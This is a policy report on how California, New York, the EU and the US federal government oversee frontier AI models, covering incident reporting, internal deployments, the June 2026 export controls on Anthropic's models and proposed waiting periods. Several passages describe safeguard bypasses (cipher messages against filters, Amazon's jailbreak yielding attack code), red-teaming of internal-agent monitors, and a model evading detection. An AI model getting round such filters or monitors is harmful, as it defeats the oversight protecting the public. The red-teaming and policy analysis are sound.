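New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats much of California's law, including the size thresholds, the definition of an incident and the quarterly summaries.

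New York gives developers less time to report an incident. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that has the facts may therefore already be late even if it has not yet concluded that an incident occurred. It needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often. New York may also share the summaries with other government bodies, and Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

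New York also requires large developers to register, which California does not. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is open and companies have until 1 January 2027. The office in charge, DIGIT, is part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's AI Act requires the earliest notice. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches a threshold of training computation or "high-impact capabilities", or after the developer learns that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* still includes this deadline in the text as amended to 27 July 2026. The duty can arise before training has finished, when the developer may not know what the model will be able to do. The notice mainly establishes that the model belongs to the Act's most strictly regulated class, models with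 "systemic risk".

The Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A Code of Practice gives the details. Companies can follow the Code or show compliance with the Act another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed Model Report before putting a model on the market. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The longest deadline is 15 days. Signatories must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting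 Government Notifications* (2025).

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Act in force; Code voluntary |
| Early notice | None | Developer registers | Two weeks after a model reaches the threshold |
| At or before release | Public report | Public report | Model Report to the AI Office |
| Internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months | Summary of risk assessments every three months | Covered in part, but the boundaries are unclear |
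| Incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate 24-hour rule |

### Three gaps

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper identify three weaknesses in how these laws treat internal models. They think lawmakers borrowed too much from product safety, where a company develops a product and then sells it, and most of the danger comes from customers using it.

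Unclear scope is one of the weaknesses. Both state laws require a developer to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. In practice, each company will have to decide whether a model counts, for example, once a hundred employees use it or once the company depends on its work.

The EU's rules are less clear. Kwon and Casper conclude that the AI Act would cover most models used only inside a company, though they note that the boundaries are untested. The Act applies to general-purpose models placed on the market, which seems to exclude a model that nobody outside the company can buy. But it also applies to AI systems that a developer puts into service for its own use, and a recital (an explanatory note) treats a model inside such a system as having reached the market. Companies usually connect internal models to tools and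 company data, which turns them into systems. Kwon and Casper also write that for purely internal models the AI Office would mainly see a company's general safety framework, because the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, since a developer whose internal model counts as being on the market should owe the Model Report too.

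Kwon and Casper also object that the rules mostly require assessments at fixed moments, while an internal model keeps changing. Suppose a company assesses a model in January. In February its engineers train the model on the company's own code, give it new tools and connect it to other models. Each change is too small to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria, but by March the model can do much more than it could in January. The EU's Code handles this better because it requires a developer to update its Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, although the developer decides what is material.

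A three-month reporting cycle is also slow compared with recent disclosures. If a company begins using a much stronger model on a random day in a 90-day cycle and mentions it in its next summary, the regulator hears about it after 45 days on average. If the company published test results after a month, as Anthropic did with Mythos, then in two cases out of three the public would find out before the regulator received the summary. The summaries would help much more with a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI had for seven months before releasing it.

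The third weakness is that only the company knows which models it has. Kwon and Casper's example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 that would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would have to know whom to ask, and a company could use a powerful model internally for years without giving them a reason to ask. New York's register will list the companies but not their models, which solves part of this problem. By comparison, the US government keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit their plans before they test a medicine on people.

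Regulators could narrow these gaps without new laws. DIGIT may write rules that require further reports, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models.

### What companies could reveal about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a list of what companies should report. The proposal covers any model that does important work in developing AI, even if the public can also use it.

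| Category | Examples of what a company would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills; how internal models differ from public ones; the share of internal computing they use |
| Use | What the models work on; how long they run without human direction; how many changes to the training system an expert reviews |
| Safety measures | How staff monitor the models; whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool the monitors |
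| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; what the company will do if a model behaves worryingly |

If companies will not report all of this, Charnock and colleagues would begin with four items: a company's safety measures, the behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond, the share of training changes that experts review, and how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones. The last item would help most with recognition lags, because outsiders can now only estimate that difference.

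Companies would report every 90 days or whenever their use of internal models changed significantly, whichever came sooner. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to meeting the Californian, New York and EU requirements with a single kind of report, similarly recommends a report each time a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If companies did this honestly, a regulator would no longer have to wait until the end of the quarter to learn about such changes.

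Companies have several reasons to resist disclosure, the most obvious being to protect trade secrets. If a company tells a regulator how much computing it devotes to internal models, the figure reveals something about its research strategy and could leak to a rival. The state laws let companies black out trade secrets in the documents they publish if they describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing short summaries, giving the details to regulators or trusted outside experts, and delaying publication of some facts until competitors can no longer use them. Kwon and Casper point out that banks, drug companies and nuclear operators already give their regulators confidential information.

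These arrangements protect methods better than they protect the knowledge that something is possible. A rival that learns what a model can do knows what to try next. A company can reasonably want to tell a regulator about a new ability before it tells the public, but it has a much weaker case for telling neither.

Leaks to criminals or hostile governments are a more serious worry, especially when a report explains how a company guards its models. Charnock and colleagues would publish general training methods but give details of monitoring systems only to trusted experts, because an attacker or a model trying to avoid detection could use them. People who receive confidential reports can also leak them, and a government employee leaked access to xAI's internal models. Regulators can limit the damage by asking what a model can do without collecting the model itself or a description of its defences.

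Reporting could also change what companies choose to find out. California asks for a summary of "any assessment", so a company that examines its models less closely has less to report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices. This is a real danger because companies often discover what their models can do only by testing them. Requiring a few standard tests would help, although some existing ones are now too easy for the best models.

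Another objection is that regulators will receive paperwork they can't evaluate. On 21 September 2026, 102 days before the law takes effect, New York announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office can charge large developers for its costs, so a lack of money need not stop it from hiring engineers. Secrecy makes a shortage of expertise worse, because an official who doesn't understand a report can't show it to others who might. Lyman Briggs created the same problem when he locked the MAUD Committee's reports in his safe.

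### Who can check what a company reports?

A report that nobody can check does little to shorten the belief lag. Careful and careless companies can both write that their internal models are under control, so the statement is weak evidence that they are. An admission of danger is somewhat more believable because it invites regulation, but a company may also make one to convince investors that its models are powerful.

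Charnock and colleagues think developers have little reason to mislead regulators, because a false statement leaves a written record. California and New York both prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, 0.2 per cent of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer. New York's rises to $3 million after the first violation. Embarrassment would probably worry a company more than the fine, but only if somebody discovered the falsehood.

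Outside evaluators are the most likely to discover an unrecognized capability. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also published the first assessment of internal AI use to cover several companies. For that report, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR use the strongest models they had internally. This assessment comes close to what a regulator needs, and it shows that companies can open their internal models to outsiders without releasing them publicly.

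However, all four companies gave this access voluntarily and could refuse next time, so evaluators have a reason to avoid annoying them. Neither state law requires an outside evaluation of a model. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside experts, and New York copied the rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final text left out the independent audits and whistleblower protections in earlier versions.

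Employees can also tell the authorities what a company has left out. California forbids developers to punish certain employees for, or bar them by contract from, telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and brief their directors at least quarterly.

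But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover the mathematician or programmer who first sees a new ability. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, but a model can become dangerous without the company breaking any rule. The AI law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public, so it would not have protected the people who told Axios about OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models. New York's RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, but employees there can report through the state attorney general's portal for whistleblowers in technology companies, which her office publicised in September.

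### Federal agreements and bills

The federal government has no comparable law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests models when developers agree to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the centre and its British counterpart unreleased versions of the filters that stop their models from answering dangerous requests. The government testers found ways past the filters, including messages in cipher, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. Officials who find a flaw themselves don't have to rely on the company's account of it, so this testing shortens the belief lag as well as the disclosure lag, but only for what companies choose to hand over.

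On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on what the White House calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, Axios, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

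The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance.

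None of these commitments obliges a company to tell the government what its models can do. The auditors also have no deadline, so a company could hire one on 31 December and keep its promise without anyone having examined a model. A good auditor could still make a company's statements more credible, provided it can see internal models and someone outside the company can read its findings. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

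Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI rules in court, and California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it. The White House told Newsday that conflicting state laws would hold back American innovation. Companies fairly complain that they must file similar reports in several places. To address this, both states allow a developer to follow an equally strict federal rule on incidents instead, but no federal law yet imposes such a rule on AI developers.

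Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three, it would do the most to reveal internal models, because evaluators could see a model before the company had decided whether to release it or mention it in a report.

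### Which delay could each rule shorten?

| Rule | Binding in December 2026? | Delay it could shorten | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report at release | California yes; New York from January | Public's disclosure lag | Nothing is due before release |
| Three-monthly summary of internal risks | California yes; New York from January | State office's disclosure lag | The company decides what to assess |
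| Incident reports | California and EU yes; New York from January | Authorities' disclosure lag | The company must notice the incident first |
| EU notice of a powerful model | Yes | Commission's disclosure lag | Few details of what the model can do |
| EU Model Report | Under the voluntary Code | AI Office's disclosure and belief lags | Unclear for internal models |
| Whistleblower protection | California yes | Authorities' disclosure lag | Covers few employees |
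| Auditors under the White House accord | No | Belief lag, mainly of company boards | No date for finishing |
| Evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI) | No | Government's disclosure and belief lags | Only a draft |
| Approval before release (MONITOR) | No | The harm done by a long decision lag | Triggered by release |

The binding rules mainly shorten the disclosure lag, mostly for officials. A confidential report to California or New York officials doesn't inform the public, who will still learn about a model when the company announces it, releases it or information leaks. None of the rules in the table directly shortens the implementation lag.

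The state reporting rules also don't shorten the decision lag. They give neither California's office nor New York's the power to stop a company from using a model because a report is alarming. An approval rule like the one in the MONITOR Act might not make officials decide any faster, but the company would have to wait for their decision before releasing the model, whereas a reporting rule lets it release the model while they are still deciding.

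The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that delaying a release widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. The company can keep using the model for its own research while customers, outside researchers and most officials have only an older one. At the recent rate of progress, a seven-month delay means the company's model can handle tasks about 3 times as long as the public one can, and adding a three-month review would raise that to about 5 times. The public would also have less experience of what AI can do, which could lengthen its belief lag.

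This is a good argument against starting a review only when a company is ready to release a model. It is much weaker against reporting rules, which need not delay anything. A release can also do harm if defenders need time to prepare. A government could avoid most of the extra delay by starting its review when a company first uses a model internally, since companies already spend weeks or months testing and using their most advanced models before a possible release. The law would have to specify exactly when internal use begins, which neither California's nor New York's does.

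## How fast can governments respond once they know?

When a government needs a new law to deal with a capability, the decision and implementation lags together usually last years. In June 2026, however, the US Department of Commerce restricted two Anthropic models three days after their release, and Anthropic switched them off within hours. The department could move quickly because it used an existing power. It also acted on evidence that Anthropic disputed.

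### Decision lags since the Wright brothers

| Technology | Clock starts | Decision | Decision lag | Takes effect | Implementation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (US) | Public flights, August 1908 | Air Commerce Act, 20 May 1926 | 17 years 9 months | First safety rules, 31 December 1926 | 7 months |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | Scientists' warning, July 1974 | Federal guidelines, 23 June 1976 | 1 year 11 months | At once | None |
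| Ozone-depleting chemicals (worldwide) | Scientific paper, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 | 13 years 3 months | 1 January 1989 | 15 months |
| AI (US) | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Executive order, 30 October 2023 | 11 months | Reporting duties, January 2024 | 3 months |
| AI (EU) | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | AI Act adopted, 21 May 2024 | 18 months | Duties for general-purpose models, 2 August 2025 | 14 months |

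The starting dates are not strictly comparable. Crowds had seen the Wrights fly by August 1908, so that is a fair date for acceptance. The 1974 ozone paper only predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly agreed in September 1976, and counting from then shortens the decision lag to 11 years. ChatGPT convinced the public that chatbots worked, but not that they were dangerous.

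The delay in regulating aviation looks worse than it was, because there was little civil flying to regulate before the First World War. Connecticut passed its own law in 1911. After the war, pilots bought cheap surplus warplanes, and the crashes put off passengers and investors. By the 1920s aircraft makers were themselves asking for federal rules.

The biologists doing recombinant DNA experiments raised the alarm themselves and asked colleagues to pause the riskiest ones. The National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research, so it could make its guidelines a condition of its grants without waiting for Congress. Researchers could continue many experiments by using specially weakened bacteria. But the guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money.

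Governments restricted CFCs sooner where substitutes were readily available. American agencies banned them from most spray cans in 1978 under existing laws, because manufacturers could use other propellants or a simple pump. Refrigerators had no ready substitute, and governments did not agree to limit CFCs generally until 1987. By then British scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica, and DuPont, the largest producer, had come out in favour of international limits. DuPont's support mattered a great deal because a few chemical companies made most of the world's supply.

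President Biden could issue an order on AI within eleven months because he used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their most powerful models. Only a few companies were training models that large, and several had already promised to test theirs before release. The order was just as easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it.

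The EU's law is harder to revoke, but it took longer, even though the European Commission had proposed it nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The original draft mainly concerned particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act's first bans applied from February 2025. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, 26 months after the Act was adopted.

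### Orders and requests in June 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on voluntary reviews of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts both models, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 22 June | The Five Eyes agencies issue a joint warning |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI gives selected companies GPT-5.6 |
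| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The order of 2 June invited developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that it closely resembled the mandatory requirement Trump had revoked. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that both versions ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days after the order, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic through a separate measure.

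Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on computer security. The Commerce letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

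Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect immediately because the department does not have to publish a draft rule and invite comments. Commerce had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed this letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

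The legal basis for the controls was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that the letter restricted nearly all foreigners while citing a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Even if that law covers AI models, letting a foreigner query a model may not count as exporting it, because the user receives answers and not the model's weights. The government has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign developer can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. A legal technology company challenged the controls in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted them.

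The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

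Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that older models and open Chinese ones could already do what Amazon had described. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. But if Anthropic and CyberScoop are right, the government withdrew a new model over an ability that attackers could easily get from other models.

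The controls lasted 18 days and changed what Anthropic does. It trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick notice of serious ways around their safeguards.

Two White House offices asked but did not order OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". About 20 companies took part (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this should not become "the long-term default", but that agreeing was the best route to a broad release. It released the model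 to the public 13 days later.

No law required OpenAI to agree, but the government's request was probably more persuasive because Anthropic's models were still under export controls when the preview began. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

The Five Eyes cyber agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could only advise. In a statement on 22 June, they warned that frontier models would transform both attacks and defences: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They urged organisations to replace old systems, repair flaws faster and disconnect what doesn't need to be online. The Financial Times, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, objected that the agencies had not made clear what governments themselves were doing.

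CyberScoop estimates that open models are six to eight months behind the leading companies' models. By that estimate, a model with the abilities Fable had in June will become available for anyone to download between December 2026 and February 2027. Organisations that took the warning seriously therefore had about half a year to act on it.

### How much changes before a law starts?

The formula for release delays also works for laws, with the time before a law starts, T, in place of the delay, and D again the doubling time:

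gap = 2^(T/D)

If a law takes 18 months and capability doubles every six months, capability will double three times in that period, so the law will first apply to models eight times as capable as those that prompted it. Changing either number changes this result greatly.

| Time before the law applies | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 129 days |
|---|---|---|---|
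| 3 months (California's SB 53) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 9 months (New York's RAISE Act) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 18 months | 2.8 | 8 | 19 |
| 26 months (enforcement of the EU's rules) | 4.5 | 20 | 70 |

The last column uses METR's recent doubling time. That figure is uncertain, so the entry for an 18-month wait could be anywhere from 11 to 39. These factors are only a rough guide to how outdated a law will be, because task length does not measure danger.

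The table also leaves out the time lawmakers take to decide. If Congress took 17 months to pass an AI law, as it did to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the AI law took effect 18 months later, capability would have grown 57-fold by then, assuming it doubled every six months.

Lawmakers can avoid some of this problem by writing the goal into the law and letting an agency update the tests. A duty to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons still makes sense when models are eight times as capable, but a law that lists particular tests may be useless by then because the new models will pass them all.

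### Deciding in advance

Lawmakers can shorten the decision lag by granting a power before anyone needs it. In June, a few days before the Commerce letter, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the US government block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks. He would limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

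Commerce's letter took effect as quickly as such a power would, but without those limits. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Standards need not add much delay if Congress writes them beforehand. Testing takes time, but a law could allow a short suspension that lapses unless testers confirm the danger. In Fable's case, such a law would have forced an early answer on whether other models could do the same thing.

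An automatic trigger removes the need for a decision in each case. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to the most strictly regulated class. Officials can apply that rule quickly, but it measures the computing used in training rather than what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

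Anthropic is drafting a trigger based on danger with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily attackers could use it and how easily they could find it. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's account is correct. The companies have an interest in a scale that rarely calls for withdrawing a product, so a government would want its own testers to do the scoring.

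The Montreal Protocol is a useful compromise between fixed rules and fresh negotiations. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without every country having to ratify a new treaty. In 1987 they planned only to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

### Would a waiting period help?

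Governments could also slow the technology down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same faster. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the 14-day wait could get longer.

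A waiting period would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could go on using the older model. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one. During a wait of W days, the company does work that the new model would have helped it finish in W/s days, so the time lost is

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by 7 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 45. The 90-day wait causes a delay of 18 days if the model makes research only a quarter faster, and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule would therefore slow companies only a little while AI contributes modestly to research, but much more in the situation that Amodei fears.

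The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he considers a case in which six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. The proposed legal wait would add at most 360 to 540 days, which is still less time than the EU needed to bring its AI Act fully into force after adopting it.

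A pause is more useful if testers and officials act during it. Fourteen days is barely enough for METR to run one set of tests. In 60 to 90 days, testers could study a model properly, and the government could take the kind of executive action it took in June. Congress would almost certainly not pass a law in that time, so the testers' findings would matter only if an official already had the authority to extend the pause.

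Companies would also have to agree on when training ends and which models are strong enough to count. Amodei's outline includes evaluators inside the company, who could check this. Competition is a harder problem. If Chinese models really are only 90 days behind, American companies may be unwilling to wait that long unless Chinese companies do too. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

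### The case against haste

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can change a technology's course fairly easily while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time they do, companies and customers have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

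Amodei used the first half of this argument to explain why Anthropic had favoured disclosure rules over stricter ones. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could have burdened companies and missed the real risks. He thinks the risks became clear enough in 2026 to justify binding rules. A sceptic could point to the Fable controls, which interrupted many users' work over a flaw that may have been minor.

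But waiting to learn more works less well when the technology changes quickly. If capability doubles every six months, a government that studies today's models for a year will apply its findings to models four times as capable. Some findings, such as how companies respond to incidents, will still hold, but the tests may no longer be valid.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. The DNA guidelines fit this advice. They were strict in 1976, when nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, and the National Institutes of Health began relaxing them within a few years as the worst fears failed to come true, without needing Congress to repeal anything. Biden's order was just as easy to reverse, but when Trump revoked it on his first day in office, he was not responding to new evidence that powerful models were safe.

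How much a delay matters also depends on how a company releases its model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because the model ran on computers under its control, so a government could have waited a month and still had it switched off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep copies anywhere in the world, and no later order will get them all back. The argument for acting before release is therefore much stronger for a powerful open model than for one like Fable.
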